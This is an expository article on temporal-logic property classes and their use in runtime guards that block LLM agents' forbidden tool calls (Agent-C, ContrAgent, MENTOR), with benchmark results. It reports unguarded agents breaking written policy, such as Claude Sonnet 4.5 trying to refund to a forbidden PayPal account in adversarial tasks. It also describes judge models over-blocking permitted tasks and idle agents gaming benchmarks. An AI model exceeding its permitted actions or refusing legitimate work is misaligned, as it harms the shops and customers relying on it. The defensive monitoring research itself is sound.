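# Temporal-logic requirements for AI agents: safety, liveness, recurrence and convergence

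## Runs, formulas and the four classes

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how things change over time. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed the best known of them, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 as a language for proving programs correct. LTL suits programs that must keep interacting with their surroundings rather than deliver a final result. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives operating systems and the control programs of industrial plants as examples.

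AI agents are often programs of this sort. An agent built on a language model reads a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result and calls the next tool. Many requirements for such an agent concern the order and repetition of these steps. For example, it should ask before it deletes a file, and it should not stop halfway. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 studies (34%). Three of the 13 translate ordinary language into temporal logic and involve no agent, as the reviewers noted when they rescreened a sample of papers.

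Temporal logic can express four basic kinds of requirement on an agent: that a condition holds at every step, at some step, infinitely often, or at every step from some point on. The kind of requirement determines what evidence could show that an agent has broken it and what sort of argument could show that the agent never will.

### Runs and propositions

A run, also called a trace, is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on that an agent and its environment go through. Whoever writes the requirement chooses what a state contains. For a language-model agent, it might be the latest tool call with its arguments and result, and for a robot, a set of positions and speeds. A proposition is a statement that is either true or false at each step, such as "the agent is sending an e-mail now". Formulas are evaluated using these truth values without checking them, so if the software that reads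 the agent's log records a saved draft as a sent message, every formula containing the proposition "sent" is evaluated with the wrong value.

LTL in its standard form deals with endless runs, whereas most agents stop sooner or later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, bridge the gap by repeating the final state for ever, and Manna and Pnueli also allow an endless series of dummy events after the end. The choice can change the verdict. Suppose that a state records the latest tool call and that the last thing an agent did before it shut down was to look at the inbox. With the final state repeated, the agent looks at the inbox for ever; with dummy events, it never does so again. (Versions of the logic for finite runs also exist, with truth conditions of their own.)

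### The operators

LTL builds formulas from propositions, the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and a few operators that refer to later steps. Four of them are enough here:

- X p ("next") is true at step i if p is true at step i + 1.
- F p ("eventually", from "finally") is true at step i if p is true at step i or at some later step.
- G p ("always", from "globally") is true at step i if p is true at step i and at every later step.
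- p U q ("until") is true at step i if q is true at some step k, with k = i or later, and p is true at every step from i up to but not including k.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. A program satisfies a formula if every run it can produce does, which is a far stronger condition than every observed run satisfying the formula. Many older papers write □ for G and ◇ for F.

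"Eventually" includes the present, so F p is true if p holds now. "Until" requires that the awaited condition eventually holds, so (¬pay) U approved means that approval comes and no payment comes before it. A weaker operator, W ("weak until" or "unless"), drops the requirement that approval comes, so a run with no approval and no payment satisfies (¬pay) W approved. F q means the same as true U q, and G p means the same as ¬F ¬p.

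Nested formulas are easiest to read from the inside out. F p is true at a given step if p holds there or later. GF p requires F p to be true at every step, so however far the run has gone, p will hold again. FG p requires G p to be true at some step, so p holds at that step and every later one. With these two combinations, the four basic requirements can be written as follows for an office assistant.

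| Class | Basic formula | A run satisfies it if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (safety) | G p | p holds at every step | No e-mail goes to an address outside the firm |
| Eventually (guarantee) | F p | p holds at one step at least | The expense report goes out |
| Infinitely often (recurrence) | GF p | however far the run has gone, p will hold again | The agent keeps coming back to the inbox |
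| Eventually always (persistence) | FG p | p holds for ever from some step on | After enough corrections, every invoice stays in the right folder |

Three of these formulas contain no deadline. An agent that looks at the inbox at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies GF p, although the gaps grow without limit. An agent can misfile any finite number of invoices and still satisfy FG p.

### Four formulas on three runs

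The differences show up on simple runs, each made of a short beginning and a loop that repeats forever. In run A, p holds at step 2 and never again. In run B, p holds at every second step, starting at step 0. In run C, p is false at steps 0 to 4 and true from step 5 on.

| Formula | Run A: p once | Run B: p every second step | Run C: p from step 5 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | false | false | false |
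| FG p | false | false | true |
| GF p | false | true | true |
| F p | true | true | true |

For runs of this shape, F p is true if p holds at some step, and G p is true if p holds at every step. The other two formulas depend only on the loop. GF p is true if p holds at some step of the loop, and FG p is true if p holds at every step of the loop.

Read from top to bottom, a column never changes from true back to false. This is no accident of the three runs, because the formulas form a chain of implications:

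G p ⇒ FG p ⇒ GF p ⇒ F p

If p holds at every step, then it holds from some step on, namely step 0. If p holds from step n on, then for any step i, p holds at the later of i and n, which is at or after i. If for every step p holds at that step or a later one, then this is true for step 0, so p holds at least once. None of the arrows can be reversed, because run C satisfies FG p but not G p, run B satisfies GF p but not FG p, and run A satisfies F p but not GF p.

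### Classes built from finite beginnings

A class contains many requirements besides its basic formula. For example, "The agent never deletes a file without a confirmation beforehand" is an "always" requirement, but no single state shows whether the agent has kept it, so one has to look back over the run so far. Manna and Pnueli therefore define the classes through finite beginnings of runs, arguing that sets of finite sequences are easy to understand.

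They take a property to be simply a set of endless runs, the ones that have the property. Let Φ be any set of finite sequences of states. Four properties then arise from it. A run belongs to

- A(Φ) if all its finite beginnings lie in Φ,
- E(Φ) if at least one of them does,
- R(Φ) if infinitely many do,
- P(Φ) if all but finitely many do.

A property is a safety property if it equals A(Φ) for some set Φ of beginnings. It is a guarantee property if it equals E(Φ) for some Φ, a recurrence property if it equals R(Φ), and a persistence property if it equals P(Φ). If Φ is the set of all beginnings whose last step satisfies p, then A(Φ), E(Φ), R(Φ) and P(Φ) are the properties expressed by G p, F p, GF p and FG p, respectively. If Φ is the set of all beginnings in which every deletion comes after a confirmation, then A(Φ) is the rule about deleting files.

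A property's class therefore depends on which runs satisfy it, not on how the formula is written. The deletion rule is another example. In a version of the logic with past operators, it can be written as G(delete → O confirm), where O p ("once") means that p holds now or held at some earlier step. The formula (¬delete) W confirm does not begin with G, but exactly the same runs satisfy it, so it also expresses a safety property.

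The definition also gives a way to show that a property is not a safety property. Manna and Pnueli prove that a safety property contains every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued into some run in the property. Any finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies GF p by appending a sequence in which p always holds. If GF p were a safety property, it would therefore contain every run, but it excludes runs in which p never holds. The same argument shows that F p and FG p are not safety properties.

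### Dualities and the order of the classes

The complement of a safety property is always a guarantee property, and the complement of a recurrence property is always a persistence property, because ¬G p is equivalent to F ¬p and ¬GF p is equivalent to FG ¬p. The reverse also holds in both cases.

The dualities describe what a violation looks like. A single e-mail sent outside the firm violates "no e-mail ever leaves the firm". A run violates "the agent keeps coming back to the inbox" only if, from some step on, the agent never looks at the inbox again, so no finite period of neglect, however long, is enough to establish a violation.

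Manna and Pnueli then order the classes by inclusion. Neither safety nor guarantee contains the other. Combining their members with "and", "or" and "not" produces a larger class called obligation. An example is F p → F q, which can say that if the agent ever meets a corrupted file, it sends an alert at some step of the run. Recurrence and persistence are larger still. Neither contains the other, and the properties they share are exactly the obligation properties. The largest class, reactivity, consists of all combinations of recurrence and persistence properties and covers everything LTL can express.

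GF request → GF answer is a typical reactivity formula. It means that if requests keep coming for ever, answers do too. An agent could ignore the first thousand requests and still satisfy it. Manna and Pnueli warn against designing a program to use this freedom, because no program can wait to see whether the requests will be infinite in number. A sensible design tries to answer every request, and the formula still holds if a finite number go unanswered.

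Recurrence (GF p) is easier for software to handle than persistence (FG p), although the two are duals. Many verification tools translate a formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an endless run step by step and accepts it if the machine passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For GF p, the machine only has to enter an accepting state each time p holds. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, use FG p as their example of a property that no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts. A deterministic machine has only one possible move at each step, and the run so far does not determine whether p will hold from then on. A nondeterministic machine can switch at any step to a state that requires p from then on, and it accepts the run if at least one choice of step works.

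### Implication is not inclusion

The chain G p ⇒ FG p ⇒ GF p ⇒ F p orders the formulas by strength, but it does not give the order of the classes. The safety class does not lie inside the guarantee class, even though G p implies F p, and the persistence class does not lie inside the recurrence class, even though FG p implies GF p.

Implication compares which runs satisfy two formulas about the same p, whereas inclusion compares which sets of runs two classes can define when we are free to choose what replaces p. One such choice is H p, which means "p has held at every step so far". Manna and Pnueli show that G p is equivalent to GF(H p). If p first fails at step 7, H p is true only at steps 0 to 6, so it is not true infinitely often. If p never fails, H p is true at every step. The safety property G p is therefore also a recurrence property, and because G p is also equivalent to FG(H p),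 it is a persistence property too.

Guarantee properties can also be written as recurrence or convergence properties. F p is equivalent to both GF(O p) and FG(O p), because O p ("p has held at least once") stays true after it first becomes true.

Every safety property is therefore also a recurrence property and a persistence property. When people call a requirement a recurrence property, they usually mean that it belongs to none of the smaller classes. Spot, a tool for working with LTL formulas and automata, can print either the most precise class of a formula or all of its classes. Spot's *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli* shows both outputs for the formula a U b. Its most precise class is guarantee, and its full list of classes is guarantee, obligation, persistence, recurrence and reactivity.

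### Safety and liveness

The division of properties into safety and liveness is much older than the four classes. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, wanted to verify programs in which several processes run at once. Ordinary programs already had the notions of partial correctness, meaning that the program never stops with a wrong result, and termination, meaning that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so Lamport had to generalise these notions. In his wording, a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Owicki and Lamport (1982) gave these their best-known form, in which something bad never happens and something good eventually does.

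Lamport's worked example of safety is a buffer with room for b messages, which one process fills and another empties. The number of messages n must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport attaches conditions to the points of the program, checks that they are true at the start and that no single step makes them false, and derives the bounds from them. Because he was proving safety, he could allow unrealistic runs in which only one of the two processes ever takes a step. A liveness proof would have had to exclude such runs, because a process that never gets a turn makes no progress. Assumptions that exclude them are called fairness assumptions.

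Alpern and Schneider later gave exact definitions. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in P. The bad thing therefore happens at an identifiable step and cannot be remedied. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a run in P, so the good thing remains possible whatever has happened so far.

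Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, (¬pay) U approved is not a safety property, because a run in which nothing ever happens violates it but has no identifiable moment of failure. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing that happens later can repair a payment made before approval. It is the conjunction of (¬pay) W approved, a safety property, and F approved, a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

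To prove this for a property P, let S be the set of all runs whose every finite beginning has a continuation in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of the runs in P together with all runs outside S. Any run in both S and L must be in P, so the intersection of S and L is P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

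A second theorem in the same paper shows that, if there are at least two different states, a and b, every property P is also the intersection of two liveness properties. The first contains P and all runs that eventually stay in a for ever, and the second contains P and all runs that eventually stay in b for ever. Both are liveness properties because any finite beginning can be continued into either kind of ending, and their intersection is P because no run can end in both ways. Even "no e-mail goes to an address outside the firm" is the intersection of two liveness properties. The class is so broad that we learn little about a requirement from knowing only that it is a liveness property.

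The division matters in practice because safety and liveness are proved differently. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves, as in the buffer example. Proving liveness takes a well-foundedness argument, which uses a quantity that measures the distance to the good thing and cannot keep shrinking forever. If an agent's list of open tasks gets shorter every few steps and never gets longer, it must eventually be empty. In their 1987 paper, Alpern and Schneider established this link between properties and proof methods for a large class of properties, where earlier authors had relied on experience.

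### A clash of names

The terms are easy to confuse, especially now that people apply them to AI. In the technical sense, "liveness" covers F p, GF p and FG p, provided that p can happen, but many writers use the word only for F p. A guarantee property is also not always a liveness property. For example, a U b is a guarantee property because a finite beginning is enough to fulfil it, but it is not a liveness property because a finite beginning can also violate it. Manna and Pnueli call the safety-liveness classification and their own division into classes orthogonal in a sense. They show that any property in one of the non-safety classes is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property of that same class. The names of the classes vary between their papers, as they acknowledge.

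Adding a deadline changes where a requirement falls in the hierarchy. "The report goes out at some point" is a guarantee property. "The report goes out within ten steps" is both a guarantee property and a safety property, because the first ten steps always settle whether it holds. Spot's diagram of the hierarchy puts such properties in an unnamed compartment at the very bottom.

"Safety" is also ambiguous. In AI research it usually means the absence of harm. In the technical sense, a safety property is one that any violating run breaks at a definite step. "The agent reveals a password at every step" is therefore a safety property, although nobody would want an agent that has it. Dantas and colleagues define a "safety property" of an agent's plan as any formula in LTL or in two related logics. Their definition includes "the expense report goes out at some point", which in the technical sense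 is the standard example of liveness. The plainer names (always, eventually, infinitely often, eventually always) avoid most of this confusion.

### A checklist for incomplete specifications

Engineers commonly specify a system by listing its required properties. Manna and Pnueli see good reasons for this, since the list leaves the design open and lets engineers add, drop or change one property without touching the others. But the list may omit a necessary property, and a useless system could then satisfy it.

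Their example is mutual exclusion. Two processes share something that only one may use at a time, such as a printer, and each has a "critical section", the part of its program that uses it. The obvious requirement is that the two are never in their critical sections together, G ¬(in C₁ ∧ in C₂). A program that never lets either process in also satisfies this, so the specification must also require that a process trying to enter eventually gets in, G(in Tᵢ → F in Cᵢ), where Tᵢ is the part of the program in which process i waits for its turn. This second requirement is a response property, "every request gets an answer", and belongs to the recurrence class.

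Similarly, an office assistant whose only instruction is never to write to outside addresses can comply by doing nothing. In general, an idle agent satisfies any set of prohibitions that does not prohibit idleness itself.

As a remedy, Manna and Pnueli propose using the classes as a checklist. For each class, the person writing the specification asks whether a property of that type is relevant to the system and whether it is already listed. For the assistant, this means asking what it must never do, and also whether there is a task it must complete, a duty it must keep returning to, or a behavior it must settle into.

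The remedy is partial, as Manna and Pnueli say. A checklist of types can show that a whole type is missing, but not that one prohibition out of twenty is. They also overstate slightly when they write that the liveness requirement makes the mutual-exclusion specification complete. The requirement puts no limit on how long a process waits, so one process could get a thousand turns before the other gets its first. Specifying the order of service requires another safety property, and later in the paper they give the formula for serving requests in order of arrival.

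In 1998, Dwyer and colleagues published a catalogue of specification patterns, which are ready-made formulas for requirements that engineers often need. Spot's page sorts the catalogue's 55 LTL formulas by their most precise class, and the counts show how common each class is among frequently used specifications.

| Most precise class | Number of patterns |
|---|---|
| Safety | 37 |
| Recurrence | 12 |
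| Obligation | 2 |
| Reactivity | 2 |
| Guarantee | 1 |
| Persistence | 1 |

Two thirds of the catalogue's entries are safety properties. The figures don't measure how often people use each entry, and the catalogue is much older than language-model agents, so they are only a rough indication of what people will want to require of an agent.

The single persistence formula is G ¬p₀ ∨ F(p₀ ∧ (¬p₁ W p₂)). It holds if p₀ never happens, or if at some step p₀ happens and from that step on p₁ does not happen unless p₂ happens first. For an agent, it could mean that after a login no payment takes place before an approval. It is a persistence formula because the approval may never come, in which case no payments can occur from some step on. Plain FG p, the requirement that a system settle into correct behaviour, is not among the 55.

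## Always: an agent that must check before it acts

A rule of the form "never do this unless that has happened first" is a safety requirement. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules on a language-model agent's tool calls. Agent-C checks each call just before it runs, whereas another system, SOTERIA, checks a whole plan before the agent starts.

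The main example comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test responds using tools that read and change a database. Under the shop's policy, the agent must confirm the customer's identity, by e-mail address or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. In one task, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. Kamath and colleagues ran this task with DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's output against a written policy. The agent opened the order and told the customer what was in it without first confirming her identity. A filter that examines each call in isolation would miss this violation, because opening an order is normally allowed and breaks the policy only when the identity check has not come first.

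### One rule in three notations

Under this rule, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up a user by e-mail address, the lookup found someone, the order exists, and that person owns it.

Leaving aside the check that the order exists, we can write this in temporal logic as

G(open(o) → O identified(owner of o)), for every order o.

Here open(o) means that the agent is calling `get_order_details` for order o, identified(u) means that a lookup has returned user u, and O is the past operator "once". The formula has the same shape as the rule about confirming deletions, so it expresses a safety property. Plain LTL would need a separate copy of the formula for every order number, because LTL propositions carry no data.

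Agent-C has its own rule language, which does handle data. Slightly shortened, the rule looks like this:

```
before( get_order_details(o), True,
        f: find_user_id_by_email(any),
        output(f) ≠ "not found" ∧ owner(o) = output(f) ∧ exists(o) )
```

The four arguments are the guarded call, a condition for when the rule applies (`True` means always), the call that must come earlier, and a condition that links the two calls. The functions `owner` and `exists` read the shop's database without changing it. The tools' developers have to supply them because the conversation so far may not show who owns an order. This version accepts only identification by e-mail. For another tool, Kamath and colleagues join an e-mail rule and a name-and-zip rule with "or".

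Agent-C then translates the rule into first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there is", with the steps of the run as numbers:

∀t: call(t) = get_order_details → ∃t′ < t: call(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ result(t′) ≠ "not found" ∧ owner(t) = result(t′) ∧ exists(t)

"Always" becomes "for every step t", and "once" becomes "there is an earlier step t′". The terms owner(t) and exists(t) stand for what the database showed about the order just before step t.

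### The solver call

Agent-C writes down the run so far as a list of facts, such as "the call at step 0 was a lookup by e-mail, and its result was this user". It adds the model's new call and the rules, and passes everything as a formula to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. The formula doesn't fix the steps after the new call, except that the run must end at some point and stay ended. It is therefore satisfiable exactly if the run, including the new call, has at least one continuation that keeps all the rules.

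Suppose the agent's first call is to open Sofia Li's order. The rule requires a lookup at some step before step 0, but there is no such step, so no values can make the formula true and Agent-C rejects the call. If the agent has already looked up her e-mail address and the result matches the owner of the order, the formula is satisfiable and Agent-C allows the call.

Kamath and colleagues point out that Agent-C would be too strict if it instead required every continuation of a run to keep the rules, because a run that has kept them so far can nearly always break them later.

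Formulas with quantifiers and text operations can be too hard for a solver. Agent-C gives Z3 two minutes and accepts a call only if Z3 finds the formula satisfiable. A timeout may therefore block a harmless call, but it does not allow a violation.

### Generating the next call

Rejecting a call is not enough to get the customer served. Agent-C also steers the model towards a permitted call, and with open-weight models it does so while the model is still generating text:

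1. The model generates the name of a tool. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C checks only whether the run may end there.
2. The model generates the arguments one by one. If one has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C discards that argument alone.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the relevant facts from the database and runs the solver.
4. If the solver finds the formula satisfiable, the tool runs, and Agent-C adds the call and its result to the record of the run.
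5. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call back to the tool's name, and the model tries again with a penalty against repeating the same violation. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message, which the model sees at its next turn.

In another τ-bench task, the small open model Qwen3-8B first tried to open an order without identifying the customer. After the rejection, it looked the customer up by name and zip code, then completed the task.

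Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal the probabilities that step 5 depends on, so for those models Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. Kamath and colleagues tested both this repeated prompting and fine-grained backtracking with Qwen3-8B. Neither method allowed any violations, but the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks within the rules with backtracking and 36.5% with repeated prompting. Repeated prompting also discarded about 257 generated tokens (pieces of words) per use of the agent, compared with 18 for backtracking.

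### Bad beginnings

Always properties are the easiest kind to enforce because, by Alpern and Schneider's definition, every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If the shortest such beginning has n steps, the first n − 1 steps can still be continued without violating the property. A monitor can therefore prevent the violation by blocking step n, and the run can then continue another way or stop.

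Agent-C's solver call tests for bad beginnings. For the agent that opens Sofia Li's order without a lookup, the shortest bad beginning is one step long, and Agent-C stops the run before that step. The method fails only if the rules contradict one another so badly that no run can keep them, which makes even the empty run a bad beginning.

By contrast, "the refund goes out at some point" has no bad beginnings as long as a refund remains possible, so a monitor for this requirement never has a step to block. Agent-C's language includes an `After` rule, which can require the agent to close every file it opens, but Agent-C cannot enforce it in the same way. If the model ends the session before meeting such a requirement, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in error.

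To enforce even a prohibition, the monitor has to see every relevant event and be able to block the step that completes the violation. It can block an agent's tool calls, but by the time a result appears, the call has already run. The monitor therefore can't prevent violations of the rule "no order that the agent opens contains another customer's address", because it sees the address only after the order has been opened. Agent-C avoids this problem by allowing rules to refer only to the results of earlier calls.

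### Proof by inductive invariant

A monitor checks one run at a time. Proving that a program keeps an always property in every run usually requires an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Lamport's buffer proof uses conditions of this kind.

The difficulty is that a condition can be true in every state that the program ever reaches and still not be inductive. Consider an assistant that deletes a file only after the user has agreed. Its state consists of three yes-or-no values, `confirmed`, `queued` and `deleted`, all of them false at the start. It can take three steps:

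- Confirm: the user agrees, and `confirmed` becomes true.
- Queue: if `confirmed` is true, `queued` becomes true.
- Delete: if `queued` is true, `deleted` becomes true.

We want to prove G(deleted → confirmed). The condition "deleted → confirmed" holds at the start, and neither Confirm nor Queue can make it false. But Delete can make it false from a state where only `queued` is true. The condition holds in that state because nothing has been deleted yet. The assistant can never reach that state, but the condition alone does not rule it out, so the proof fails.

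The remedy is to prove more. Take the stronger condition

(deleted → confirmed) ∧ (queued → confirmed).

The stronger condition is true at the start. Confirm preserves it by making `confirmed` true. Queue preserves it because it runs only if `confirmed` is already true. Delete runs only if `queued` is true, and the added part then guarantees that `confirmed` is true. The stronger condition is therefore inductive and implies the one we wanted.

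Sometimes a proof of this kind fails because the program has a real fault. Suppose we add a Withdraw step that lets the user take back the confirmation as long as the file still exists. Withdraw makes `confirmed` false but leaves `queued` true, so it breaks the stronger condition. No further strengthening can help, because the assistant can now go through Confirm, Queue, Withdraw and Delete in that order. The program itself has to change, for instance by having Withdraw also empty the queue.

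Kamath and colleagues' proof for Agent-C follows the same pattern. One kind of step puts a call that has passed the check in a waiting slot, and another moves it from the slot into the record of the run. The condition "the record breaks no rule" is not inductive, because it can hold while a forbidden call is in the slot, and a step could then move that call into the record. They therefore also require that adding the waiting call to the record would break no rule, and they show that each kind of step preserves the combined condition.

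The proof holds whatever calls the language model generates, so the guarantee carries over from one model to another. However, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the database while the agent is working. If an order changes hands between the check and the call, the agent acts on information that is no longer true, like the assistant whose user has withdrawn the confirmation.

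### What the tests measured

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. The agents ran on three open-weight models (Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two closed ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). On the open models, they compared Agent-C with systems including DynaGuard and AgentSpec, which lets developers write rules that take effect when triggered.

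The paper uses three main measures. Conformance is the share of runs that keep the policy. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes while keeping the policy. Harm is the share of adversarial tasks in which the agent breaks the policy and carries out the forbidden request. The table gives all three as percentages, and it gives conformance only for the ordinary tasks.

| Model | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility | Harm, retail / airline |
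|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 | 13.7 / 5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 | 19.6 / 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 | 2.0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 29.4 / 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 | 0 / 0 |
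| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 | 3.9 / 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 | 0 / 0 |

The rules that decide whether a finished run conforms are the same rules that Agent-C enforced during the run, so a score of 100% is guaranteed if the proof is right and the program has no bugs. The experiment therefore tests the software, which passed with five models. It doesn't show that the rules capture everything in the shop's policy, because a mistake in a rule would affect both the guard and the score. The zeros for harm add little, since a run counts as harmful only if it breaks the policy.

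The unguarded agents had the policy in their instructions and still broke it often. In the adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 4 of 17 cases. In one task, the customer had paid by credit card but insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, and the model tried to issue it.

Agent-C had higher utility than no guard with every model in both settings, even though utility was the measure on which it could have done badly. Part of the gain may come from the definition, since an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task that it completes while breaking a rule. Some of the differences are also tiny, such as the airline gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less than one task in 50. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had higher airline utility than Agent-C. The original abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* put the overall utility of Claude Sonnet 4.5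 at 71.8% without Agent-C and 75.2% with it. The abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference gives 66.1% and 69.3%, which match the detailed results if the two settings are pooled by number of tasks.

The checks slow the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, 44% longer than the 333 seconds it took without a guard. It took 409 seconds under AgentSpec and 494 under DynaGuard. The relative slowdown was larger for the smaller models. With Qwen3-8B, a retail task took 331 seconds instead of 149. Agent-C hardly changed the use of graphics memory, whereas DynaGuard needed about 14 gigabytes more than the unguarded agent because it runs a second language model.

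### Supervision by contract

ContrAgent, a newer system presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), blocks calls on the same principle but writes each requirement as a contract. The contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For example, the assumption might be that the approval service returns valid data, and the guarantee that the agent issues no refund before approval and none above $42. If the agent tries to refund $50 after approval, the refund would permanently violate the guarantee, so ContrAgent blocks the call. Because the contract separates assumptions from guarantees, the record also shows whether the agent or its surroundings were at fault.

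ContrAgent first checks whether each proposition is true of the proposed call, then updates a finite automaton, or an equivalent formula, for each contract. The work per call does not grow with the length of the run, and ContrAgent does not need access to the model's token probabilities. Xiao and colleagues also use the contracts to grade finished runs. They prove that blocking and grading agree on whether a safety guarantee was violated, provided that the assumption held. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also uses a single specification for both blocking and grading.

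The main live test ran an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark of written procedures in seven areas such as banking and health care. Here "success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that are not carried out.

| Guard | Success (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 32 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
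| Second language model as judge | 24 | 98 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds to a task that otherwise took about two seconds. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% for the agent with the procedure in its prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Success with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, so the guard kept the weaker agent within the rules but did not make it more capable.

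The benchmark supplies the labels for permitted and forbidden tasks, so this test is more independent than Agent-C's conformance score. It is not fully independent, because Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from the benchmark's own procedures. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of. The contracts did less well in a replay of old runs, where they caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rest to requirements that the contracts did not cover.

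### The agent that does nothing

The second language model in the SOPBench test blocked nearly everything it should have, but also much that it should have allowed. At the extreme, an agent that does nothing satisfies every prohibition, so it would score 100% on safety and zero on success.

Such an agent is easy to spot on SOPBench, which counts success only on tasks the agent is allowed to complete. But it can pass some tasks on τ-bench, which mainly compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In some of these tasks nothing should change, for instance when the customer has no right to a refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that immediately returns without doing anything passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

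An idle agent has perfect conformance, so its airline utility would also be 38%. With Agent-C, the three Qwen3 models reached between 35% and 39%, compared with 12% to 17% without a guard. A guard could produce a gain of that size just by preventing wrong changes to the database, even if the agent handled no additional bookings. The retail results are much harder to explain that way, because the same models reached between 42% and 53% where an idle agent would get 6%.

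## Eventually: an agent that must finish the booking

An idle agent fails any requirement that something must happen. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds such requirements into a guard for language-model agents. The guard starts from a manual written for human employees, such as a company's rules for business travel. Like Agent-C, it blocks tool calls that would break the rules. It also points the agent to the call that would bring the task closer to completion.

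### A business trip in three formulas

In the paper's main example, a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. Under the manual, the agent must check the distance before it books anything, and it may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km. It may book business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

For a trip from x to y, the first two rules and the task itself become three formulas (with slightly shortened names):

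- ¬(book_train(x, y) ∨ book_flight(x, y)) W check_distance(x, y)
- G(short(x, y) → G ¬book_flight(x, y))
- F(train_booked(x, y) ∨ flight_booked(x, y))

The first formula is a weak-until rule. The second forbids flights on a route once short(x, y) holds, meaning that a distance check has returned less than 500 km. Both are safety properties. An agent that checks the distance and then stops satisfies both but violates the third formula. MENTOR interprets all three over finite runs, so "eventually" means before the run ends.

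The propositions in the third formula refer to confirmed results, whereas book_train and book_flight refer to attempts, so a booking that the airline rejects doesn't fulfil the requirement. Each route has its own copy of the formulas, since otherwise a distance check for Toronto–Chicago would permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

An open duty is an obligation that has taken effect but that the agent has not yet fulfilled. Here the duty to book opens with the user's request, stays open through the distance check and any failed attempts, and closes when a booking succeeds. If the manual excuses the agent under some condition r, the formula must include r, as in F(booked ∨ r).

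The business-class rule concerns the content of a call, so MENTOR handles it separately with Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses. If the agent proposes a business-class flight that the record does not justify, Z3 can search for permitted values and find economy class.

### From the manual to the formulas

Three language-model agents translate the manual. The translator reads the manual and the list of tools, then writes the formulas. The evaluator uses the manual to invent test runs, each a series of calls and results, and labels each run compliant or not. An ordinary program then applies the formulas to the test runs and lists every run where the verdict differs from the label.

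The translator sees these disagreements first. It can revise its formulas, or it can contest a label by citing the manual, and the evaluator then reviews that label. The orchestrator coordinates the exchange and settles any remaining disagreements. The loop ends when the formulas and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, agreement is evidence for the formulas but does not prove them right. The evaluator is a language model reading the same text as the translator, so both can misread a sentence in the same way. Results also depend on which model writes the formulas. In one set of tasks, the small agent Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three runs on 64% of the tasks when Claude Opus 5 had written the formulas, and on 34% when a Claude Sonnet model had.

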